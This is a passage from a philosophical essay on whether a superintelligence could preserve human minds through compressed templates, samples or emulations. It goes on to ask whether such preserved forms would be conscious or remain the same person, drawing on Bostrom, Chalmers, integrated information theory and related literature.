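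Commenters on that essay objected that natural selection can maintain several variants. Some variants help their carriers only while they are rare, so they neither die out nor take over, and differences in personality may persist for this reason. One commenter also suggested that about 2% of people may be unable to recognise faces, and that others rarely notice because these people develop ways to hide it. These are good objections to calling people clones, but they barely weaken the compression version of the claim. Even if humans came in two entirely different designs, a superintelligence could store two templates and use one bit per person to record which applied.

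A more serious problem is that the argument applies only to inherited design. When a commenter asked whether it also applied to ideas, Yudkowsky said no, because people can change many parts of an idea at once. Dorothy may share her capacity for fear with nearly everyone, but she doesn't share her memory of being bitten that widely.

The brain's inherited design contains at most 750 megabytes of information, because genes can't pass on more than they contain. Suppose a superintelligence has already compressed Dorothy's scan as far as it can without comparing her to anyone else. If it then stores the inherited design once for everybody, it saves at most another 750 megabytes per person. It could save a little more by storing shared knowledge, such as the English language, only once, but Landauer estimated that everything a person consciously learns comes to only about 125 megabytes.

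If Dorothy's scan still takes up petabytes after compression, the template saves little space. But most of that data might record accidents of growth that make no difference to her. If the superintelligence could safely drop them, the template might contain most of what remained. So how well minds compress depends largely on how much of a brain's wiring is accidental and whether those accidents matter.

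### What differs between brains

Some wiring varies a lot without any obvious effect. Lu, Tapia and colleagues (2009), in *The Interscutularis Muscle Connectome*, traced every nerve fibre that controls a small muscle at the base of a mouse's ear. They mapped six of these muscles from four mice. Each muscle had about 15 nerve fibres and 200 muscle fibres. All six followed the same general pattern, in which most nerve fibres controlled a few muscle fibres and a few controlled many. But the branches differed between mice, and even between the left and right sides of the same mouse. Both sides have the same genes, so the genes can't have determined every branch. However, this is a simple circuit outside the brain, and a mouse doesn't store memories in it.

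Insect brains are more uniform. In *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* (2023), Schlegel and colleagues compared a complete map of one fruit fly's brain with a partial map of another's. The flies had similar numbers of most types of cell, and the strong connections were largely the same in both. But the exact strengths of connections varied a surprising amount, even within one animal. One fly also had almost twice as many cells as the other of the most common type in the mushroom body, a structure needed for learning and memory.

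The published version of that comparison, *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (2024), reports that nearly all the neurons in the partial map had a match of similar shape in the complete one. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2023) suggests that one fly's map should be useful for studying any normal fly. It also notes that some wiring in the mushroom body had appeared nearly random, although researchers have since found some order in it. A template therefore seems to suit most of a fly's brain but may work less well for the mushroom body, which holds what the fly has learned.

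A template doesn't shorten the description of random wiring. Suppose that, in both the template and Dorothy's brain, each of 1,000 cells connects to 100 others at random. A cell in her brain and its counterpart in the template will share only about ten connections. To turn the template's list into hers, the superintelligence would have to delete about 90 connections and add about 90 others, so it would be shorter to list her 100 connections directly.

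The superintelligence couldn't safely assume that random wiring is unimportant. If a group of Dorothy's cells came to respond to dogs by chance, her memory of being bitten by a dog might consist of changes to those cells' synapses. Making the same changes in the template wouldn't reproduce the memory, because the corresponding cells there would probably respond to something else. The superintelligence would have to work out what she remembers and then store it in a different way, which is much harder than recording differences and would probably lose some information.

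Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of even one human brain, so researchers compare people using scans that show which regions tend to be active together. At this level, a template works fairly well. In *Connectotyping* (2014), a model of one person's brain activity predicted that person's activity best but also accounted for much of the variation in other people's. *Idiosyncrasy and generalizability of contraceptive- and hormone-related functional connectomes* (2025) found that shared and individual features influenced these patterns about equally.

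Separate templates for different groups would probably not help much. *Large Individual Differences in Functional Connectivity in the Context of Major Depression* (2024) followed people with and without depression for eight weeks. Shared and individual patterns together explained more than 95% of the variation in functional connectivity, while diagnosis, treatment and sex had effects of only 0.3% to 1.2%. Individual variation was low in the main areas for sensation and movement, so these areas are the best candidates for a shared template.

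*Inferring the heritability of large-scale functional networks* (2021) also describes earlier work in which individuals were identified from their scans with up to 99% accuracy. But it takes only 33 bits to pick one person out of eight billion, so identifying Dorothy tells us very little about how long her list of differences would have to be. Each region in these scans also contains a huge number of neurons, so two brains could look almost identical region by region and still have very different synapses.

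### What a sample is meant to preserve

A superintelligence that values humanity as a species might be satisfied with one working prototype and enough variation for a healthy society. This could preserve the species without preserving any particular person, just as a breeding programme can preserve tigers without keeping any particular tiger.

A superintelligence that values human variety has to decide how many variants to keep. For the 100 dispositions, the rate-distortion formula is now R(D) = H(0.1) − H(D) for error rates D below 10%. Halving the template's error rate to 5% takes about 0.18 bits per disposition, or 18 bits in total, which means storing roughly 300,000 minds. The average person would then differ from the nearest stored mind on about five answers.

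Someone who values variety may not want the collection with the lowest average error. That collection has many variants of common kinds of people and may have nobody much like the most unusual ones. A collector interested in human extremes would choose differently, and a superintelligence that kept humans for its own enjoyment might choose only variants it liked, as in the case of edited humans.

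If the superintelligence values each individual, no sample is enough unless a person can survive as a type. Dorothy's brother might enjoy talking to somebody who agreed with her about 95 things out of 100, but even agreement on all 100 would leave out most of her life.

The variants would also matter in their own right if they were conscious. Shulman and Bostrom describe how economic pressure could lead people to erase obsolete digital minds and replace them with newer ones, so that huge numbers lived only briefly. A superintelligence that cared only about its collection might run a variant for an afternoon and then erase that run, since it could start another from the file and the collection would lose nothing. The variant might lose a long life it could otherwise have had.

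### Emma, the average of thousands

The prototype must be a typical human who can think. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional company that builds something similar in 2080. The company uses scans of thousands of high-functioning volunteers to build an emulation called Emma, setting many of her parameters to the volunteers' average. At first, her processing is so incoherent that it would be a stretch to say she has any beliefs. After the equivalent of several million years of trial-and-error adjustments, she resembles someone who is dreaming or psychotic. She becomes coherent only after about another million years.

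We can't learn from the story how long such a process would take, but averaging could plausibly go wrong. If Dorothy drives round one side of the infirmary and a colleague drives round the other, the average of their routes goes through the wards. *Cognitive-Behavioral Predictors of Individual Variability of Functional Connectivity in Healthy Young Adults* (2026) describes a similar problem in brain scans of people recalling memories. The group's pattern of activity did not represent the patterns of individuals, who differed partly because they used different strategies.

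This problem doesn't affect the compression version, because nobody has to run the template. Even the incoherent early Emma could serve as a reference for storing Dorothy if the list of differences were complete. In the sample version, a superintelligence could avoid averaging by choosing a fairly typical real person, which would also preserve at least one individual.

Emma doesn't preserve any of the volunteers she was made from, and in the story, uploading any of them would still require a large technological leap. She isn't especially typical either, because the company chose high-functioning people and then spent millions of subjective years adjusting the result. Someone who cares only about preserving the species might accept her, since her design is human. But averaging removes the differences between people that someone who values variety wants to keep, and making more copies of her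 doesn't restore them.

Once she is coherent, Emma is also a new person whom others can mistreat. Bradley and Saad use her to illustrate ten ways people might wrong an AI while trying to align its goals with theirs. The company erases her memories and deceives her about whether she is in the real world. It also finds that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation, so it can put her back into that state repeatedly. A superintelligence that kept a human prototype because it was useful could treat its copies the same way.

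### Running the common parts once

A prototype saves less when minds are running than when they are in storage. Dorothy and her brother could share one stored program for recognising faces, but it would still have to run separately for each face. A superintelligence saves computing only when two minds process the same information, because it can then do the work once and use the result for both.

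A superintelligence could share computation between very similar minds in identical surroundings. Suppose it makes a second Dorothy who is the same except that no dog ever bit her, and puts the two at simulated bus stops on identical streets. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the missing bite has no effect until a dog appears ten minutes later. The superintelligence could run everything they have in common once, then separate them when the dog arrives. During those ten minutes, there might be two streams of experience or only one.

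In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) examined a simpler case, in which two separate brains are in exactly the same state. He used "Duplication" for the view that they have two streams of experience and "Unification" for the view that they have only one. The number of streams is a separate question from the number of people, since two people might literally share one experience.

Bostrom defended Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would not add any pain to the world, so pain would be no reason to object to the copying. The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thought quite likely. Chance would then produce every possible brain state somewhere, and under Unification we could never cause or prevent any experience, because it would already exist elsewhere.

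Unification, the view that identical experiences count only once, would also make it hard to learn from observation. The radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but in an infinite universe some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1 degrees. Our measurement is still good evidence because, if the true temperature is 2.7 degrees, far more observers will measure 2.7 than 3.1. Under unification, however, the two measurements could be equally common whatever the true temperature is.

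Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same sensory inputs. A surgeon swaps matching pieces between them, one at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you start as one of the brains, there is no moment when you move, yet you end up at the other end of the table. Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replied that there could have been two streams of experience throughout, whether or not we say that the brains changed places.

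In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, a participant who signed himself Bruno called Bostrom's argument about the infinite universe "wishful thinking". He argued that even if all experiences occur, some could still be rarer than others, and that this was enough to preserve ethics. He admitted that showing this would require solving a further problem in his own theory. His complaint has some force, since a view can have terrible ethical consequences and still be true. But comparing how common experiences are requires a way to measure how much of each there is, and Unification makes that harder to provide.

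Even if Duplication is true, the two Dorothys may not have separate experiences while they share a run. To find out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom assumed that a suitable computer program would be conscious and imagined it running on a computer made of copper wires. Engineers split every component lengthways by inserting insulation, then move the halves apart. He argued that the second stream of experience appears when the insulation goes in. Before that, the halves can't act independently, because if something blocked one side of a wire, the current would flow through the other. Afterwards, each half could respond to different inputs.

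By this test, the two Dorothys share one stream of experience until the dog appears. On Duplication, sharing the run halves the amount of experience in those ten minutes compared with running them separately. That would be a loss if they were enjoying the morning, but a gain if they had toothache. On Unification, sharing the run would make no difference, because separate runs would also have produced only one stream.

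It's less clear what happens when two minds share only some of their processing. Bostrom considered a computer in which every basic component has a duplicate, but each pair's outputs merge before reaching the next component. The duplication adds no experience, since a single component is too simple to have any. If the separate sections are large enough and stay separate long enough, parts of a second stream of experience appear. His rule is that a separate section adds experience if it would have produced experience on its own.

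Suppose the Dorothys share the processing for sight and hearing but have separate memories and emotions. If we extend Bostrom's rule to this case, they might have separate feelings about a single, shared visual experience. But if the only separate part is a small circuit for fear of dogs, which couldn't be conscious on its own, there might be just one stream of consciousness.

The number of streams might not be a whole number. Bostrom imagined a computer with unreliable parts that happened to run a conscious program without a mistake. He suggested that as the parts became more random, the quantity of experience would fall gradually, perhaps to 0.85 of a stream, while the experience felt the same, because he thought it implausible that it would suddenly disappear at some exact point. Two computers with imperfect insulation between them could similarly have somewhere between one and two streams.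 If a superintelligence let thousands of similar minds share results in this way, it couldn't learn how much experience they had by asking them, because their answers would be the same whatever the quantity.

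## Whether each form would be conscious

Dorothy Pell's brother cannot tell from a letter whether its writer feels anything, so he would need another kind of argument. Most of the arguments philosophers have offered concern a copy that reproduces a brain in fine detail. They help much less with simplified models, which a superintelligence might well prefer.

### Replacing neurons one by one

The best-known argument that a machine copy of a brain would be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) Moravec's surgeon replaced a brain layer by layer, and in this argument the surgeon goes neuron by neuron. Applied to Dorothy, it runs as follows:

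1. A surgeon replaces one of Dorothy's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, and continues until only chips are left. Her brain keeps the same organisation, so she behaves the same way throughout.
2. Suppose the all-silicon Dorothy has no experiences. Then they either stopped suddenly at one replacement or faded over many.
3. A sudden stop is implausible, because a single neuron would make the difference between a rich experience and none. No known law of nature works like that.
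4. If they faded, there was a halfway Dorothy who looked at a bright red bus and saw a tepid pink. She still insisted that it was bright red, and believed it.
5. That is implausible too, because conscious people who are rational and paying attention aren't so thoroughly wrong about their own experiences.
6. So the all-silicon Dorothy probably does have experiences.

A companion argument is meant to show that her experiences would also be of the same kind. Suppose the all-silicon Dorothy saw blue where the original saw red. If the surgeon worked in ten stages, at least one stage must have made a noticeable difference, because ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue. The surgeon could take Dorothy as she was before that stage and install the new chips as a backup circuit, with a switch. Each flip would change the colour she saw when she looked at the bus,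 but she would notice nothing, because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of her brain.

Chalmers offered these as arguments about what is plausible given the actual laws of nature, not as proofs. In 1995 he found the switching case even harder to believe than the fading one, but he now thinks the fading argument is the stronger of the two, according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025).

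### Where the argument might fail

Some critics doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. For example, some neurons seem to fire partly to clear away waste from their own metabolism, and a chip produces no such waste. Chalmers replies that his principle covers only systems with the same organisation as a brain, so it would remain true even if no silicon system could have that organisation. In that case, however, the principle would not help a superintelligence that works in silicon. A program has to do less than an implanted chip, because it only has to represent what chemicals do to the other simulated parts, while the chip has to exchange real chemicals with neighbouring living cells.

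Mogensen argues that experience needn't either stop suddenly or fade. If admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle gradually replace the bronze with gold, at some stage there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze statue, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, if consciousness is a pattern of activity in living brain tissue, there may be no definite answer to whether Dorothy is conscious at the halfway point. She either has her original vivid experience or has none, and she never sees tepid pink, so she is never both conscious and wrong about what she sees.

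Mogensen's reply needs two assumptions. The first is that consciousness can have borderline cases, which Chalmers denies. Mogensen points out that animals evolved gradually, so a sharp line between the last unconscious ancestor and the first conscious one is hard to believe. The second is that a conscious experience belongs to a pattern across the whole brain and not to separate pieces. Otherwise, a surgeon who replaced only the neurons for sight would leave Dorothy blind without her noticing, the kind of error that the original argument treats as implausible. The reply shows that someone who already believes consciousness requires living tissue can consistently keep believing it, but it gives others little reason to adopt that belief.

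A sudden stop may not be so strange either. Mogensen imagines writing a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The handwriting gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left to read. If experience is like this, whatever carries it could decay while its content stayed vivid to the end. The analogy isn't evidence that a sudden stop would happen.

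The weakest premise seems to be that rational people can't be so wrong about their experiences. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who realises in horror that she is going blind while her voice calmly reports a red object. Chalmers answers this version well by pointing out that her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, so nothing in her brain could correspond to the horror. But she might fail to notice that her sight is going. Schwitzgebel (2010) argues in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that it isn't absurd to think introspection would miss a real change if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals as before.

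Some blind people deny that they are blind, a condition called Anton syndrome. Chalmers sets these cases aside because the patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas the halfway Dorothy's is working normally. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block objects that her introspection is failing completely, and that calling it healthy just because her brain's organisation is unchanged assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

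Carrying out the experiment wouldn't settle this. Chalmers predicts that the patient would report no change, and he thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute. But the set-up guarantees that she would say this whether or not her experience had changed. The remaining argument is that it would be very odd if experience could change so easily without the person's judgements about it changing too. That has some force, particularly because the molecules in our brains are constantly changing and nobody thinks our experiences change unnoticed as a result.

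### From chips to a program

Even if a replacement argument succeeds, it applies only to a brain made of chips, one for each neuron and wired together as the neurons were. A full emulation is usually a program on a computer whose processors take turns updating a record of each neuron.

Chalmers imagines replacing Dorothy's neurons with tiny people who pass one another the same signals. Fewer and fewer people then do the work, keeping written notes of each neuron's state, until one person does it all with an enormous pile of notes. If the notes still affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons did, he thinks the system of notes has Dorothy's experiences, though the person doing the work needn't feel any of them.

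Many people find it absurd that a pile of notes could see red. Chalmers replies to similar examples that a hundred billion neurons don't seem any more likely to produce experience, yet they do. That is a fair warning about intuition, but one worker makes every change to the notes, whereas each neuron acts directly on its neighbours. Some theories of consciousness consider this difference crucial, so a superintelligence could accept the replacement argument for chips and still doubt that it applies to programs.

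The program may also run more slowly than a brain. A slow circuit wouldn't work if swapped into a fast brain, so Chalmers concedes that the switching argument can't rule out an effect of speed on the quality of experience, though he thinks such an effect would be arbitrary. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience.

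### How much organisation has to survive

The replacement argument supports at most the claim that a copy is conscious if it keeps the brain's fine-grained organisation. Chalmers defines an organisation by listing a system's components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on outside inputs. A full emulation of Dorothy keeps the organisation of her neurons, but an abstract model has no counterpart for most of them. The argument therefore gives no reason to think either that the model is conscious or that it isn't.

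Under functionalism, a simplified model could have the same mental states as the person it models, because different mechanisms can play the same causal role. Whether it does depends on how much detail we include in the role. Suppose fear is whatever dogs cause in Dorothy that makes her step back. Then a program has fear if it contains a single number that goes up when a dog appears and triggers a step back when it is high enough. Most people would want to add a racing heart, vivid memories of the bite and difficulty thinking about anything else. If the role also includes the timing of signals at every synapse, only a full emulation could play it.

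This is the grain problem. Before functionalists can say what a superintelligence may remove from Dorothy, they have to pick a level of detail, and functionalism doesn't supply one. The choice has large practical consequences, because simulating individual molecules takes many orders of magnitude more computing than simulating neuron populations.

Chalmers specifies a level of detail fine enough to determine how a system would behave in every situation. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain, and that a coarser one might be too. If groups of neurons were enough, a superintelligence could average out the individual cells in Dorothy's brain without affecting her experiences.

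However, behaviour alone doesn't exclude some very strange copies. One would be a table that numbers every possible state of Dorothy's whole brain and lists, for each number and each possible input, the next number and what she does. If we describe her brain as one component with an enormous number of states, the table has the same organisation and predicts her behaviour perfectly. It would even satisfy Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition of an emulation, which allows a one-to-one relabelling of the states. To exclude the table, we have to require that the copy have many separate parts that interact as hers do, which brings back the grain problem of deciding which parts.

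Making the replacements larger doesn't show us the right level of detail. Suppose the surgeon replaces a thousand neurons with one chip that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain but works differently inside, then does the same with a million neurons, and eventually with all of them. Dorothy's behaviour never changes. But once a chip has replaced the parts of her brain that form judgements about experience, we can no longer assume that she forms those judgements in the same way, or at all. Each enlargement weakens the claim that a rational person would be massively mistaken, and there is no obvious point at which the claim fails.

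### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation entirely by looking up replies. Its makers store in advance a sensible reply to everything a person could type in a conversation of limited length. The machine sounds intelligent, although it only finds the right entry. Block used it to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, and the same reasoning applies to experience.

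Suppose Dorothy's brother writes 100-word letters, and about ten words could sensibly come next at each point. There are then about 10^100 possible letters, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. To take account of his previous letter as well, the machine's table would need about 10^200 entries. Its makers could fill the table by running a full emulation of Dorothy once for each entry, always from the same starting point, and recording her replies. If emulations are conscious, there would be an enormous amount of experience while the makers filled the table, but probably none when the machine looked up a reply.

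So behaving like Dorothy isn't enough for consciousness, at least in principle. A functionalist can accept this, because nothing in the lookup machine plays the roles that fear and memory play in her.

But any model a superintelligence could build has limited memory, so it can't list every reply. It has to find patterns in what Dorothy would say and use them to answer letters nobody anticipated. The more situations it has to cover with a small memory, the more likely it is that the best method involves something like her beliefs, her feelings about her brother and her habit of brooding. So a compact model of her whole life is a much more serious candidate for consciousness than Block's machine.

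### Bostrom's shadow-people

Bostrom's 2003 paper on the simulation argument describes a more practical kind of imitation, which he called "shadow-people". A simulation might contain only one person, or a few people, in full, with everyone else simulated only well enough that the fully simulated people noticed nothing suspicious. It wasn't clear to him that a shadow-person would take far less computing than a fully simulated one, or even that something could behave exactly like a human without having experiences.

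How convincing a shadow-person must be depends on who is watching. If a shadow-Dorothy only has to drive a bus past a fully simulated passenger, she needs to open the doors, nod and look tired. This would take very little computing, and few people would think she had an inner life. Bostrom and Shulman think that any significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation and complexity, which this shadow-Dorothy would lack.

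A shadow-Dorothy who has to convince her brother over twenty years would need to remember what each of them had said, bear grudges for the right reasons, and react believably to a death in the family. Bostrom's doubts seem much stronger in her case. Today's digital twins don't resolve those doubts, because they aren't nearly accurate enough.

The superintelligence could also hide an imitation's mistakes. Bostrom pointed out that the director of a simulation could edit the brain of anyone who noticed a mistake, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene. If it did this whenever the brother got suspicious, it could use a much cruder Dorothy. Bostrom's doubts therefore mainly concern imitations that have to succeed without help, in circumstances that nobody has arranged for them.

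### What theories of consciousness imply

To go further, we need a theory of what makes a system conscious. The leading theories disagree, but most of them treat a prototype with variations like a full emulation. If the template records a brain in enough detail to emulate it, then applying any reasonable list of variations produces an emulation of somebody. Leaving the dog bite out of Dorothy's list would give that woman a more relaxed walk in the park, but it wouldn't make the walk any less of an experience. The list affects whose experiences they are, and the template largely determines whether there are any. (If the template is itself only an abstract model, it has the same problems as other abstract models.)

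**Global workspace theory** describes the brain as many specialised processes that mostly work unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for attention and the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, speech and planning can use it. When Dorothy sees the dog, it takes over her workspace and she stops thinking about her route.

A full emulation would reproduce the broadcasting. Mogensen notes that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of the theory, sees no reason why an accurate simulation of the relevant parts of the cortex wouldn't be conscious. Under the theory, an abstract model could also be conscious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes features such as gates that select information for wider distribution, and concludes that engineers could apparently build them into conventional computer systems.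 A superintelligence could then greatly simplify Dorothy's vision and balance, as long as their results still competed for a place in the workspace.

**Higher-order theories** require a mind to represent its own states. Dorothy's fear is conscious because some part of her mind registers that she is afraid. A thermostat represents the temperature but doesn't represent that it is doing so. A full emulation again qualifies because it copies whatever monitoring her brain does. An abstract model qualifies only if it monitors its own states. An entry that reads "afraid of dogs" wouldn't be enough, since it describes a permanent trait and doesn't track what is happening in the model now. Nor would it be enough for the model to produce the sentence "I'm frightened" without checking any internal state.

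Under both theories, a superintelligence could examine how a model works instead of relying on its behaviour. Simon and Long (2023), in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, summarise a report that does this by checking AI systems against indicators drawn from several theories. But *AI and Consciousness: Shifting Focus Towards Tractable Questions* (2026) points out that these indicators are evidence only if the right computations are enough for consciousness. The two remaining views reject that assumption.

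**Integrated information theory** (IIT) identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) explains that, on this theory, only systems with feedback loops can be conscious, so a system whose signals travel in only one direction has no experiences, whatever it can do.

Under the theory, a computer that simulates a brain could lack the brain's consciousness because its physical structure is very different. Giulio Tononi, who proposed IIT, and Christof Koch concluded in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* (2014) that digital computers running faithful simulations of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues compared a small network of on-off units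 with a basic computer that simulated it exactly. They calculated that the two differed in integrated information even though they did the same things.

On this theory, a superintelligence that replaced Dorothy's emulation with a simpler model on the same computer would lose little or none of her experience, because the emulation had almost none. Different hardware could change that. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that an artificial silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its physical causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's. To preserve Dorothy's experience, the superintelligence would have to build physical parts that affect one another as her neurons do. It couldn't let her share processors with her brother, and a stored program of her would be useful only as a plan for building her.

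Bostrom and Shulman reject IIT because they think a good theory should help explain why we talk about consciousness and how our beliefs about it are connected to it. An emulation of Dorothy would complain about her knee for the same functional reasons as she does. If IIT is right, those reasons can produce the complaints without any pain, so it is hard to see what pain contributes to Dorothy's own complaints. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also uses gradual replacement of neurons to criticise the theory. Supporters of IIT can answer that the theory is about what a system is rather than what it does, so they never expected behaviour to reveal consciousness. That answer is consistent, but they then have to explain why they use human reports of experience as their starting data.

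**Biological views** hold that consciousness depends on being alive, or on some property that only living things have. The most prominent recent statement is neuroscientist Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). On these views, all three digital forms would lack experience. Adding detail wouldn't change this, because an emulation that represented every chemical reaction in Dorothy's cells would still have no metabolism of its own.

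Functionalists reply that simulating some processes reproduces them. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding two and two does get four. The disagreement is about whether consciousness is more like digestion or more like addition. Calling the brain an information processor assumes that consciousness is like addition. But the fact that every known conscious being is alive doesn't show that it is like digestion, because every known conscious being also has a nervous system that processes information. A biological theory would be more convincing if it identified what living cells contribute to experience and explained why nothing else could do the same.

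The table below shows what each view implies when the mind is running. It assumes that the prototype's template is detailed enough for emulation.

| View | Full emulation on an ordinary computer | Abstract model on an ordinary computer | Prototype with variations on an ordinary computer | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism at the level of neurons | Conscious, with experiences like the original's | No verdict, because the model lacks the organisation that the argument covers | Conscious, with experiences that depend on the variations | Discovering that a coarser or finer level is the right one |
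| Global workspace theory | Conscious | Conscious if it keeps the competition and the broadcasting | Conscious | Removing or adding a workspace |
| Higher-order theories | Conscious | Conscious if it represents its own current states in the right way | Conscious, if the template is coherent enough to monitor itself | Removing or adding self-monitoring |
| Integrated information theory | Little or no experience | Little or no experience | Little or no experience | Hardware with a physical structure like a brain's |
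| Biological views such as Seth's | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious | Living tissue, or something that shares its essential properties |

### Why asking the model isn't enough

When Dorothy writes to her brother that her knee hurts, the damaged joint has normally caused pain, and the pain has caused her to write the words. A model fitted to her letters can produce the same sentence because people who mention their knees in letters like hers often complain about them. This is why her brother learned nothing from the model's statement that it had feelings.

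Its makers could also train it to deny having experiences, but the denial would be no better evidence than a claim to have them. *AI and Consciousness: Shifting Focus Towards Tractable Questions* notes that, after the initial training, developers usually steer what their systems say about consciousness, and that a system might shape its answers to meet the criteria for consciousness. A superintelligence that wanted to sell Dorothy to a sympathetic buyer would have a reason to build a model that gave moving answers.

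A full emulation's answers are better evidence of consciousness than a fitted model's, even if their answers are word for word the same. The emulation produces its answers through a copy of the process that produces Dorothy's. So if her reports depend on her experiences because of how her brain is organised, the emulation's reports depend on its experiences in the same way. Someone who thinks this dependence requires living cells won't accept the argument, and no answer from the emulation could change their mind.

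*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects to requiring more than convincing behaviour as evidence that a machine is conscious. We believe that other people are conscious without scanning them for a global workspace, and we would still have to infer experience from measurements of a machine's insides. Both points are true, but our belief in other people's minds also rests on knowing that they have brains like ours and came into the world the same way. When we know that somebody built a system to copy what conscious people say, we have an explanation for its words other than consciousness.

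Researchers have suggested getting around the copying by keeping all talk of consciousness out of a system's training and seeing whether it raises the subject by itself. If a model of Dorothy trained this way started to wonder whether other people saw the same red as she did, that would be hard to dismiss. The test would be difficult to carry out, because ordinary letters are full of phrases like "it felt awful", and someone would have to remove them from both the letters and the training data of any underlying language model. If the model never raised the subject, that would show very little, since babies and dogs never raise it either.

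### Whether a superintelligence could know more

A superintelligence could find out more than we can about how reports of experience arise. It could trace Dorothy's words about her knee back through an emulation of her brain, and check whether anything similar happens in a simplified model. It could also test theories on conscious humans far more thoroughly than we have. For example, global workspace and higher-order theories make different predictions about which parts of the brain must be active when a person notices something. With enough experiments, a superintelligence might discover which fits humans better, or that neither fits.

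A superintelligence would have much more trouble deciding between theories that agree about humans and disagree about computers. Someone who thinks consciousness requires only a certain organisation and someone who thinks it also requires living tissue will make the same predictions about every ordinary person and about what an emulation says and does. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent points out that we have no firm facts to rule out theories on which consciousness depends on the material as well as the organisation, and he isn't confident that a scientific understanding of consciousness is possible.

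In *AI and Consciousness* (latest draft March 2026), a sceptical overview, Schwitzgebel expects that we will soon build systems that are conscious according to some mainstream theories but not others, and that we won't be able to tell which theories are right. A superintelligence might do better by finding a theory that explains so much, so simply, that its rivals look contrived. Scientists often choose between theories this way when no single experiment can settle the question. But such a theory may not exist, and greater intelligence wouldn't by itself provide the evidence of consciousness that an emulation could never give just by sounding identical to the original person.

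If the superintelligence is conscious, it might have extra evidence, because its own case would refute the view that consciousness requires living tissue. However, it would face a version of the problem with Dorothy's letters. If it learned to talk about experience from human writing, it would have to ask whether its belief that it is conscious came from experience or from that writing. If it had no experiences, it might regard the subject as a strange human habit of speech and see no reason to preserve what people were talking about.

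If a superintelligence can't determine which forms would be conscious, it can still choose one that is more likely to be. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives a 60% chance to the view that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, 15% to IIT and 25% to a biological view. An emulation of Dorothy on an ordinary computer then has a 60% chance of being conscious. Using hardware built like her brain raises this to 75%, and leaving her alive in her body raises it to 100%. If the superintelligence splits the 60% equally between the view that a workspace is enough and the view that the organisation of individual neurons is necessary, a simplified model that keeps only the workspace has a 30% chance. A superintelligence that respects what Dorothy wants would have a strong reason to prefer the forms more likely to be conscious, and could ask her how much risk she is willing to take. One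 that only wants to forecast bus traffic would have no such reason, and might prefer a model that it was confident felt nothing.

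## Whether the preserved mind is still the same person

Even if the emulation of Dorothy Pell is conscious, it could still be somebody else. Suppose the superintelligence scans her without hurting her and starts the emulation while she is making tea. The emulation remembers her dog, resents her brother and is sure that it is Dorothy. But Dorothy is still in her kitchen, and if she burns her hand on the kettle, the emulation feels nothing. If the superintelligence then told her it was going to kill her, knowing that the emulation was doing well probably wouldn't comfort her.

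An emulation of a woman would be exactly the same whether the scan killed her or left her alive. It is therefore hard to see how her death could mean that she had moved into the computer, though it would be tempting to say so.

An emulation's belief that it is the original person doesn't show that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a machine that reads a person's complete physical state and builds a perfect duplicate in an identical box. Both lose consciousness briefly, and each wakes with the same reasons to think that he or she is the original, so neither can tell which one is right.

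People also say "she's not the same person" about someone who has changed a lot, perhaps after an illness or a divorce. That remark assumes she still exists. The question here is whether Dorothy still exists once only a preserved form of her is left.

### Three accounts of survival

Most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early 20th century have favoured psychological continuity. On this account, a future being is you if it inherits its mental features from you in the right way. Its memories, beliefs and preferences have to exist largely because yours did, so a stranger who happened to share all your opinions wouldn't be you.

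A full emulation inherits nearly everything from Dorothy through the scan. Philosophers disagree about whether copying is the right way to inherit a mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sydney Shoemaker thinks a person could move to a new brain if a machine transferred the old brain's state to it, and Peter Unger disagrees. A prototype with a complete list of differences inherits as much as the emulation, since Dorothy's brain determined every item on the list. A prototype with a short list inherits only the listed items from her, and a generated variation inherits nothing. An abstract model can inherit Dorothy's mental states only if it has mental states, which a program that predicts her votes presumably doesn't.

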